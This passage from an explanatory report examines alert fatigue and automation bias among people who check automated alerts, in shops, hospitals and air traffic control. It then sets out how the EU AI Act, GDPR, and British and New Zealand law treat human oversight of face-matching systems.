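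If associates respond the same way, a warning about a violent person should make them less willing to approach, because approaching puts them in danger, and more willing to call a guard or the police, which takes little effort and guards against a frightening outcome. After a wrong match, the shopper would then be less likely to have a chance to clear up the mistake in conversation, and more likely to face a guard or police officer who already expects violence. This prediction is based on students' answers to imaginary situations, and associates who have been attacked at work may react quite differently.

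A retailer could test much of this without putting any shopper at risk. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to passport staff's everyday work to see how many they catch. A store could use known mismatches instead. Consenting employees from another branch would walk in, and local staff would receive an alert pairing each visitor's picture with a photograph of someone else. The share of these alerts that staff confirmed would directly measure how well their check protects an innocent shopper.

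## Studies of alert fatigue in hospitals, control rooms and shops

In the experiments on automation bias, the computer was usually right, and people followed it too readily when it was wrong. Many shop alerts are less accurate, so the greater danger is that staff stop answering them, including the correct ones. Few researchers have studied this in shops. Hospitals and air traffic control offer much more evidence, because they record each alert and what the doctor or controller did next.

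### Three mechanisms with one name

"Alert fatigue" can refer to at least three different problems. The first section described two of them, habituation to repeated alerts and the "cry wolf" effect, or learned distrust. The third is overload, which means that someone gets more alerts than she has time to deal with. All three lead to unanswered alerts, but they predict different patterns:

| Mechanism | In a busy hour | After hundreds of alerts, all correct | After a few alerts, mostly false, with plenty of time |
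|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Response falls, then recovers when work is quiet | No change | No change |
| Habituation | Little change | Response falls | Little change |
| Learned distrust | Little change | No change, or response rises | Response falls |

An attendant who ignores alerts on a busy Saturday afternoon but answers them on a quiet Tuesday morning is probably overloaded. If she ignores them on Tuesday too, she may have become habituated to them or stopped trusting the system. Trying a new kind of alert on the same handset might show which. Habituation to the old alert shouldn't much affect her response to one that looks and sounds different, but distrust of the whole system might.

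The effects of false alarms, alert volume and repetition are hard to separate outside a laboratory, because a system with many false alarms also sends more alerts and repeats them more often. Distrust may also be justified. Someone who has learned that nine alerts in ten are false has judged the system accurately, even if she wrongly dismisses the one that is real.

### Which reminders clinicians accepted

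Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate some of these explanations using the electronic records of 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners. They worked for a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013 they received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted about one reminder in five but fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

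The study compared clinicians with one another. It measured the amount of work by each clinician's patients and visits per year, and the complexity of the work partly by the number of alerts per visit. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. These are the average shares of reminders that clinicians accepted:

| Measure | Clinicians above the median | Clinicians below the median |
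|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |

After adjusting for the other measures, Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative fall in acceptance, for example from 20% to 14%. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a further 10% fall. The number of visits made no clear difference.

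That last result is weaker evidence against overload than it seems, because a clinician with 2,000 visits a year may work full-time while one with 1,000 works half the week at the same pace. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so they couldn't test what happens when people have too little time for the alerts they get, as self-checkout attendants often do.

The 30% fall may be a sign of limited time. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 3 × 0.20 = 0.60 reminders per visit. If she gets a fourth and her acceptance rate falls by 30%, to 14%, she acts on 4 × 0.14 = 0.56. That is about as many as before, as one would expect if a visit has time for only so many extra tasks. This example applies a comparison between clinicians to a single clinician, so it is only suggestive, but it shows how the acceptance rate can fall steeply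 without anyone becoming less willing to respond.

Repeated alerts are also hard to interpret. Ancker and colleagues used them as a stand-in for uninformative alerts, since nobody could review more than a million alerts by hand. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of later reminders about a patient if they had overridden the first, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. Tired clinicians might behave this way, but so might attentive ones. A patient who refused a flu vaccine in October will probably refuse it in November, and the clinician doesn't need to ask again just because the reminder reappears.

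Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation by following six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and more of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. But six reminders is a very small sample, and the clinicians were already getting more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have become used to reminders in general long before the new ones arrived. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite did find a decline in doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

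Other evidence on volume is mixed. In a trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, each additional message per week cut by 41% the odds that people remembered the content. But a review of drug-alert studies found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Ancker and colleagues report both results. Differences in hospitals' software, patients and alert rules could hide an effect of volume when researchers compare hospitals.

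### When an override is the right answer

Studies of drug alerts have found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of them. Those figures are often quoted as proof of alert fatigue, but they include the alerts that deserved it. The override rate is a mixture:

override rate = precision × share of correct alerts overridden + (1 − precision) × share of wrong alerts overridden

If 10 alerts in 100 are correct, a perfect clinician overrides only the 90 wrong ones. A clinician who ignores nine alerts in ten without reading them also overrides 90, but nine of those are correct. Both have an override rate of 90%, so the rate alone does not show whether a clinician is missing correct alerts.

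Somebody has to judge the alerts to tell these two clinicians apart. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, set out to review studies that had done so. One way is to judge, for each case, whether the alert should have appeared and whether the clinician was right to override it, as *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* did at two Saudi hospitals.

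*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports a review of medical records for 382 drug alerts at a hospital, 200 of which doctors had overridden. Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so at least 172 of the 200 overrides (86%) were of irrelevant alerts.

By the same figures, at least 154 of the 182 alerts that the doctors did not override must also have been irrelevant. Following an irrelevant drug alert may be harmless, but it can mean that a patient doesn't get the best medicine. The sample makes the alerts look worse than they were, because the researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

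Some overrides are mistakes, and other alerts may contribute to them. Ancker and colleagues describe a study in which experts reviewed patients' charts to identify inappropriate overrides of drug interaction alerts. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of harm than any override rate, because it concerns alerts that the clinician should have accepted.

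A shop's count of dismissed alerts is hard to interpret for the same reason as a hospital's count of overrides. The two thirds of alerts that Rite Aid's staff left unresolved are even harder to interpret, because the record doesn't show that anyone dismissed them.

Asking staff whether they feel fatigued may not help much either, because people who have given up on a system may report less fatigue than people still trying to use it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that came at the wrong moment, such as when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. But one interviewee said of poor alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved".

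Newer monitoring devices have not solved the problem. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, nurses had switched alarms off or avoided them because of earlier experience. This count does not measure the size of the effect, and it gives a small, poor study the same weight as a large, careful one. Still, the results suggest that continuous measurement can easily produce more alerts than a ward can use.

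### Matching the response to the alarm

Laboratory experiments can hold the workload constant and change only the share of alarms that are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to that share, which psychologists call probability matching. If 75% of alarms were true, they would respond to about 75% of all alarms. The other 10% or so responded to either all of the alarms or none of them.

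Matching sounds sensible, but it is a poor rule for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and the two possible errors are equally bad. Responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Responding to a random 75% is right only this often:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

The rule also doesn't account for how much harm each error does. In the first section's example, 47% of a shop's alerts were correct. That was easily enough to justify checking a shelf, so an associate should check every time. If she followed the matching rule, she would check only 47% of the time and leave more than half of the real gaps unfilled. She would also accuse a shopper on the alert alone almost half the time, which she should never do, because 47% is nowhere near enough to justify an accusation.

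The 10% also matter to a manager who looks only at averages. A store where everyone answers half the alerts has the same response rate as one where half the staff answer every alert and the rest answer none. The first store may need better alerts, while retraining might help the second.

### What false alarms and misses do

As defined in the first section, compliance means responding when an alert comes, and reliance means trusting that all is well when none comes. The psychologist Joachim Meyer proposed that each is affected by a different fault. False alarms should reduce compliance because people believe alerts less, while misses should reduce reliance because people are less reassured by silence.

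In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and had to press a key when the gauge went out of its safe range. This happened in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each.

One group of students had no help, and another had a perfect alarm. In the false-alarm group, the alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded 32 times when nothing was wrong, so 56% of its alarms were true. In the miss-prone group, the alarm never sounded falsely but caught only eight of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

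False alarms reduced compliance, as Meyer's account predicts. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm. They responded to 93% of true alarms, but apparently only after checking the gauge, and they also agreed with about a third of the false alarms. Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded, which was appropriate because it never gave a false alarm.

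Students whose alarm gave false alarms but never missed a failure had worse joystick control than students with the perfect alarm, even on trials when no alarm sounded. This was surprising because they could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. The result suggests that they kept looking at it. False alarms had reduced both compliance and reliance. These students also detected failures less accurately and more slowly than students with no alarm at all.

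Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms damage trust more widely than misses because people notice them more. Anyone who checks a false alarm can see the mistake, while a miss may never be discovered. Shop staff may therefore think a system is less accurate than it is, or may worry about false alarms when misses are the bigger problem.

The experiment had only eight students per group, or seven in the miss-prone group after the researchers excluded one, and its systems were extremely bad. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* found a different effect on the second task. Student pilots did a task similar to flying while an alert warned of nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with the alerts less, but their control improved. They may have stopped attending to the alerts and used the time to fly.

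Frequent false alarms can make people check everything for themselves or pay less attention to the whole task. An associate with an unreliable theft alert might watch the shop floor more closely and give less attention to the customers she is serving, or she might put the handset in her pocket and keep serving. Only the second response looks like alert fatigue, but the alert has stopped being useful in both cases.

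### Controllers who kept answering

The best-known evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. A computer sends the controller a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records for 497 such alerts at facilities that handle aircraft between airports. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long this took, and whether the two aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

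Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that false alerts bred distrust. Controllers at the facilities with the highest rates of false alerts were no less likely to respond to true alerts, and no slower. Those facilities also had no more cases in which aircraft came too close to each other.

A likely reason is that the alert is a backup for controllers. They watch the traffic on radar all the time, and they often acted before the alert came. A controller can check an alert against what she already knows, and she may also see why a false one occurred. For example, the software may assume that an aircraft will keep climbing when she has just told the pilot to level off. Because she understands why that alert is wrong, it needn't make her doubt the next one.

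Answering these alerts also makes sense because looking at two aircraft takes seconds, while missing a real conflict could kill hundreds of people. By the first section's rule, they would be worth checking even if only one in a thousand were real, and about half of them were.

However, when a controller changes an aircraft's path, this shows that she dealt with the conflict, but not that she did so because of the alert. If she had already seen the problem, she would have acted even if she no longer believed the alerts. The study is therefore good evidence that false alerts did little harm to this work, but weaker evidence that controllers still trusted the alerts. Because it compares facilities with one another, it also would not reveal whether controllers at all of them had become a little slower to respond.

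False alerts may be even more common in air traffic control. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They judged which alerts were correct partly by how often and when controllers responded, so their estimates can't show whether controllers ignore correct alerts.

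An air traffic control system in West Africa produced 315 conflict alerts over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). The paper warns of a cry-wolf effect: if false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms, controllers may start to disregard those alarms too. A shop handset that buzzes the same way for a doubtful face match and a failing freezer could create the same problem.

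How far the controllers' example applies depends on what people can see without the alert. An analyst in a security operations centre, who screens warnings about possible attacks on an organisation's computers, can't watch the data as a controller watches aircraft. She has to investigate each warning to find out whether it is real, so a false one takes more of her time. Distrust of the warnings would probably do more damage there.

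Shop staff can check some alerts for themselves more easily than others. A self-checkout attendant standing near the till may have seen the shopper scan everything, and an associate can easily look at a shelf or a thermometer. An alert that a stranger at the door resembles a photograph is much harder for them to check. If an independent view protected the controllers from the cry-wolf effect, shop staff should be more prone to it with face matches than with shelf alerts of the same precision. Nobody appears to have tested this.

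### The alarm at the shop door

The oldest alert in retail is the alarm that sounds when a shopper carries an active security tag through a gate. Shops have used these systems, called electronic article surveillance, since the 1960s. They send no picture and don't identify the product, so an associate who hears the alarm has to find the shopper and check the bag against the receipt.

Shop staff who respond to security tag alarms usually find nothing wrong. Sidebottom, Thornton and colleagues (2017) cite false alarm rates as high as 93% in *A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft*. In *The Future of EAS*, a 2020 article for retailers, Peacock reports that British researchers found 96% of alarms had nothing to do with theft. Often a cashier has failed to deactivate the tag, or the shopper is carrying a tagged item from another shop. Pushchairs and balloons can also set off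 the gates.

Sidebottom and colleagues cite a study by the American researchers Read Hayes and Robert Blackwood in which shop staff responded to only 18% of 4,000 alarms. When staff did respond, they usually did not check the shopper's goods against the receipt.

Peacock gives lower figures, which he also attributes to Hayes and Blackwood, from audits of 320 American shops. In 91% of the shops, nobody acknowledged the alarm at all. When someone did, only 5% of the responses were meaningful, such as checking a receipt. Only 60% of the gates could read a product with a soft tag inside, a thin label that is often hidden in the packaging. Peacock multiplies these together to estimate a thief's chance of being asked about a stolen item:

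0.60 × 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.27%

That is fewer than three thefts in 1,000. His figures and the 18% may come from different audits, or one may refer to shops and the other to alarms. Both accounts are second-hand, but in each, most alarms went unanswered.

Peacock calls this the cry-wolf effect, and a 4% chance of theft would justify some distrust. If a proper check takes two minutes, staff would spend 50 minutes on 25 alarms to find one theft. Under the rule in the first section, a check is worthwhile only if missing a theft is at least 24 times as bad as stopping a shopper needlessly. Missing the theft of a cheap item may not be that bad, so an associate who stays at her till could be making the right decision for the shop.

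ECR Group (2016), a review of the evidence on deterring shop theft, notes that false alarms and the lack of a convincing response at the exit undermine the credibility of security tags. Thieves can learn that nobody responds to the alarm. *Evaluating the Effects of EAS on Product Sales and Loss* (Hayes and Blackwood, 2006) compared shops with and without hidden tags, 21 in all, and found no reduction in losses. Hidden tags mostly depend on somebody answering the alarm, whereas visible tags may deter thieves even if staff ignore it.

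None of those figures shows staff becoming less responsive over time. The closest evidence is a study by Adrian Beck and Palmer of a large American clothing chain, which Sidebottom and colleagues describe. The chain replaced hard plastic tags with soft ones in 355 stores. Alarms became more frequent, and staff reported that colleagues grew less likely to respond and "more likely to simply wave customers through". Losses in those stores rose by 251%, compared with 33% in the stores that kept the old tags.

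This fits alert fatigue well, since staff in the same stores responded less after alarms increased. But the evidence that they responded less comes from what staff said, and nobody seems to have counted responses. The whole increase in losses can't be attributed to fatigue either, because the new tags were harder for thieves to notice and, according to staff, easier to remove once noticed.

Staff may also ignore an alarm for reasons unrelated to how many came before it. They may not know that responding is their job, they may be serving someone else, or they may be afraid. More than a quarter of the retail workers in a survey didn't know their employer's policy on guarding the store, according to Glanzer's *Study: Retail Workers Struggling with Deviant Customers* (2023). In *Electronic Article Surveillance* (1994), Bamfield studied a British discount chain he calls Clothesco, where staff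 were reluctant to challenge suspected thieves. Shoplifters there sometimes displayed knives, and a third of branch managers were attacked in the first year.

Clothesco is also a small counterexample from retail. Four of its stores had an old tagging system that missed many tags and gave many false alarms, yet Bamfield found no evidence that staff had lost confidence in it. They said violence and blatant shoplifting had fallen somewhat since it was installed. They may have valued the gates for keeping troublemakers away, which the gates could do even if many alarms were false. But Bamfield relied on company records and interviews with head office staff and four branch managers, so he can't show whether anyone went to the door when the alarm sounded.

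That is about all the direct evidence from shops, and much of it is more than ten years old. No published study appears to have tracked how shop staff responded as alerts accumulated while also separating correct alerts from false ones and recording how busy staff were. Without all three kinds of data, researchers cannot tell which mechanism explains how staff respond.

There is even less evidence on the newer camera alerts. Foodstuffs North Island published how often staff approached someone after a face match, but not whether this changed during the trial. Unlike a beeping gate, a camera alert goes to particular staff and usually includes a picture or clip, so they can dismiss some false alarms without stopping anyone. But it can also reach them all day, anywhere in the shop, whereas someone at the back may never hear the gate.

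## What the law requires of the person who checks

Experiments and field studies suggest that people accept many wrong alerts and ignore many correct ones. Legislators still rely on a human check to make some automated systems acceptable. The most detailed rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation whose heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Shops in Britain and New Zealand must instead follow their own countries' privacy laws, which have less detail on how a person should check.

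### Understanding, disregarding and stopping the system

Most of the duties in Article 14 of the Act fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. It has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
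- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or something similar.

They need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A retailer could therefore probably let associates dismiss alerts but allow only a manager to switch the system off.

The duty about automation bias is limited because people can be aware of a bias without resisting it. Skitka's students knew that their computer could make mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the retailer decides whether staff have to read alerts while serving customers.

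Article 14 doesn't mention alert fatigue. The omission is understandable because the law is meant to protect people from what a system does, and an ignored face match usually costs the store money without harming the shopper. But a provider could satisfy the wording about over-reliance with a system whose alerts nobody reads, even when one correctly warns about someone violent.

### Two people, separately

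An extra rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. The retailer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

EU or national law can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. A supermarket's own guards don't qualify, even when they catch thieves, because the Act defines law enforcement as work done by public authorities or on their behalf.

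The requirement to check separately is stricter than the procedure at Foodstuffs North Island, where two people must agree but the second may already know the first person's answer.

The rule also covers any "action or decision" based on the match. On a plain reading, that includes quietly watching a shopper, so a shop with only one trained person on duty could not do even that.

The two people confirm the identification, meaning that the face at the door belongs to the person on the watchlist. The rule does not cover the next step, which is finding that person in the shop. Sainsbury's says its staff went wrong at that step.

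### What the retailer has to do

Under the Act, the retailer is a deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out its duties. The retailer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act doesn't define authority or specify how much support is enough. Unlike the EDPS checklist, it doesn't set a maximum number of alerts per person.

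The article's other duties would also have changed a lot at Rite Aid. A deployer must monitor the system in use, and suspend it if the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, which would be hard to reconcile with Rite Aid's alleged instruction to hide the technology from shoppers.

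### Which store systems the rules cover

Having an associate make the final decision does not exempt a retailer from these duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A provider can claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as narrow procedural ones, but adding a person to the process is not enough to qualify.

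| Store system | Likely position under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Cameras that compare people walking in with a watchlist | High-risk, and the two-person rule applies |
| Self-checkout cameras that only recognise objects | Not high-risk |
| Cameras that look for suspicious gestures | Depends on what the software infers |
| Shelf, stock, refrigeration and price systems | Not on the list |
| Software that scores associates' behaviour | High-risk, to protect the associates |

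Face matching is high-risk if it is meant to identify people, works without their active involvement, and compares them with a reference database. Telling people about the cameras doesn't make them actively involved, so a sign at the shop door would not take a system outside the rules. The guidelines treat surveillance cameras on the walls or ceiling of a metro station as remote, and ordinary shop cameras seem similar.

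But the European Commission's draft guidelines also contain an example that retailers may try to use. The Commission does not count a camera that looks for banned fans at a stadium entrance as remote, because people have to step in front of it to get in. A shop whose doors opened only after each customer had faced a camera could make the same argument. If the argument succeeded, the two-person rule would not apply, even though the shop was turning people away because of a face match. The Commission could close this gap in the final version.

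Gesture detection is harder to classify. Movements can count as biometric data, but a system with no database of people to compare them with doesn't identify anyone. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of a police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture", which counts as emotion recognition and is therefore high-risk. Software that only detects a hand putting a bottle into a coat probably doesn't count as emotion recognition, but it may well do so if its supplier claims that it can spot nervous shoppers or an intention to steal.

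Most stock alerts fall outside Article 14 because the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and doesn't include them. They can still become part of a high-risk system if the retailer uses them to judge its staff. Suppose an associate gets an alert about an empty shelf on her handset, and AI software rates how quickly she answers and sends the rating to her manager. That system monitors and evaluates a worker, which is one of the listed uses.

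The European Commission's *Employment* gives scheduling software that assigns the best shifts to highly rated workers as an example of a high-risk system. An app that suggests busy areas to couriers is not high-risk, as long as they can ignore it without penalty and nobody keeps a record of who did. But under Article 14, the person overseeing the staff-rating system would be whoever reviews the ratings, not the associate who receives the shelf alert.

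### When the duties start

None of the high-risk duties described above apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

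- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including remote face matching and software that evaluates workers
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had come out, and it covered providers' quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Retailers therefore have no official standard for how separate two checks have to be.

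Article 111 of the Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A retailer that installs cameras in 2027 might therefore avoid the two-person rule for years.

### When a person's check counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The exceptions are much narrower for biometric data used to identify someone, and shoppers don't give explicit consent by entering a shop. A retailer that uses face matching therefore has a strong reason to show that a person makes the decision.

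A retailer could instead argue that sending someone out of a shop isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply. That may be right for a single awkward conversation, but it is less convincing for a lifetime ban, a call to the police, or an entry on a watchlist that many shops share.

Guidelines endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities say that the person who checks a system's output needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If that person routinely applies the output without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

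The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA sent it a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, applicants could have been left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to.

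Warren Rajah faced a similar gap when Sainsbury's referred him to Facewatch, which had no record of him. If a store relies heavily on matches from an outside supplier, a shopper could argue that the supplier's match was the real decision. The comparison isn't exact, because a credit score predicts how someone will behave, while a face match is meant to identify them. British courts can take the judgment into account but aren't bound by it.

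The judgment depended on what lenders did in practice, so a store's own alert log could become evidence. As with doctors, though, the override rate alone would prove little. A court would also need to know what staff did when the alerts were wrong.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

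The Act made it easier to take solely automated decisions using most kinds of data. Organisations can do so if they tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Decisions that rely on biometric identification are still tightly restricted. The quality of the associate's check therefore matters much more for a face match than, for example, for software that refuses a refund because of a customer's purchase history.

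Under the ICO's guidance on AI, reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh other factors instead of just applying it. A manager who looks at the two photographs, the entrance footage and the shopper would probably meet that standard.

An apology and a voucher the next day may be the right response to a mistake, but they come after the decision, so they can't make the original check meaningful.

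### New Zealand's test of proportion

New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025 requires an organisation to establish three things before it collects biometric information: that collecting it is effective for a lawful purpose, that no reasonable alternative would carry less privacy risk, and that the benefits are proportionate to the risks. The organisation must also adopt reasonable safeguards, which can include oversight by trained people. The Code has no equivalent of Article 22 and no two-person rule.

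The Code took effect on 3 November 2025, and organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. It has legal force, so a shopper can complain to the Privacy Commissioner and may then be able to take the case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal.

Under the Code, the human check is one safeguard among several. Having a person check alerts doesn't justify a retailer's system if the check is poor, but a retailer with a small watchlist and a high threshold might need less from its staff. The disadvantage is that "reasonable" is vaguer than "at least two". The two-person check at Foodstuffs comes from the company's own procedure, which the Commissioner examined in his inquiry, and the Code would not necessarily require another retailer to copy it.

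### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, most of which relied on some form of human discretion or review. His argument has two steps:

1. People mostly can't do the checking that these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, they defer to it when it is wrong, and they overrule it when it is right.
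2. A rule that requires the check anyway makes a flawed system look safe. Governments can adopt algorithms they would otherwise have had to reject, and when something goes wrong, they and their suppliers can point to the person who was supposed to catch it.

Green wrote about governments, but the first step of the argument also fits face matching in shops well, given how poorly passport staff matched faces. The second step is harder to prove because it assumes that retailers would have used less facial recognition, or better systems, if they couldn't promise a human check. Sainsbury's and Facewatch tell the public that people review alerts, but nobody knows what the companies would have done if they couldn't say so.

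In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the person nearest an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, that person takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. An associate with a handset can be in much the same position if the screen shows "match" and she cannot see how weak the match is.

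Workers can still be at fault under Elish's account. At Rotorua, staff banned a woman who had shown them identification, and a more careful person might have stopped. But blame should depend partly on how much control someone had. An associate who skipped a check deserves more blame if she had the time and training to do it than if she had neither.

### Two replies

The best reply to Green is to accept most of his first step. If associates can't make a bad system safe, the law can put the duty on the organisation that chose the system, the threshold and the staffing. Article 26 partly does this, and so did the US order against Rite Aid. Green proposes something similar. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to show that it is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then to submit their case for public review. The AI Act doesn't require that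 much of a retailer.

The organisation's duty can still fall on the associate. If the company gives her an hour of training and a form to sign, it has a record that she was competent, which it can use against her after a mistake. The duty protects her only if a regulator looks at what she could actually do.

The other reply is that oversight can be tested. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance testing doesn't easily cover requirements such as staying aware of automation bias. A retailer can easily check that staff attended a course, but to find out whether they catch wrong matches, it has to show them some, for example by using volunteers as described earlier.

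The number of tests needed is manageable. If staff would accept 5% of wrong matches, the chance that they reject all of n test matches is:

0.95ⁿ

For n = 60, that is about 4.6%, so a retailer whose staff rejected all 60 could be fairly confident that they accept fewer than one wrong match in 20. Sixty tests would be a lot for one store with two alerts a week, but easy for a chain of 50 stores. A chain-wide result might hide a bad store, though.

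Tests like this address Green's criticism only if a bad result has consequences. The AI Act sets no pass mark for the person who checks, so a retailer could find that its staff accept a third of wrong matches, give them another course, and keep using the alerts.

### An alert that she may dismiss

In an invented case, a supermarket in Lisbon is using a new face-match system in January 2028. An associate gets an alert with two photographs, a similarity score, and buttons marked "confirm" and "dismiss". The staff handbook allows her to dismiss any alert. But AI software rates employees partly on how often they confirm alerts, and anyone who dismisses more than two in a month gets a formal warning. She has already dismissed two this month. She thinks the photographs show different men, but she can see that a colleague has confirmed the match. She confirms it too, and a guard bans the shopper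 for life.

Suppose a shop worker gets a warning whenever she dismisses an alert, even if she is right, and a warning is as bad for her as ten embarrassing apologies. If she confirms a wrong match, she has to make one apology at most. If she considers only her own interests, she should therefore confirm the match even when she is certain that it's wrong, which makes her share in the decision zero by Douer and Meyer's measure.

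The provider may have met its duties under Article 14, since the system shows the score and has a button for disregarding the match. The retailer has probably broken Article 26. The handbook gives the associate authority, but the warnings take it away, and it's hard to call that "necessary support". The two-person rule has probably failed as well, because she saw her colleague's answer and neither of them was free to disagree. If so, the guard should not have acted.

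The software that rates employees is probably a high-risk system in its own right. The European Commission's draft guidelines exempt systems that protect property, but only if they are used purely and exclusively for such purposes. This software also leads to warnings, so the exemption probably doesn't cover it.

Under the GDPR, the shopper could argue that the decision was solely automated because nobody with the real power to change it looked at the match. The retailer's best argument would be that the associate had dismissed two alerts that month, so she evidently had that power, but this is evidence only about the first two alerts, not the third. If a court agreed with the shopper and found that a lifetime ban had a significant effect, the retailer would need one of the narrow exceptions for biometric data, and it probably wouldn't qualify.

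In Manchester, the same facts would raise much the same question about meaningful involvement, but the two-person rule would not apply. In Auckland, the Privacy Commissioner could ask whether a check is a reasonable safeguard if staff are punished for using it.

The retailer has a legitimate worry that some associates may dismiss alerts without looking, and a manager needs a way to notice. The manager could review a sample of both confirmed and dismissed alerts and ask about the careless decisions of either kind. Counting only dismissals treats every confirmation as correct, so the manager would see nothing wrong with this alert until the shopper complained. The company could then call it human error and still give the associate her warning.

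## Changes to alerts and procedures that have been tested

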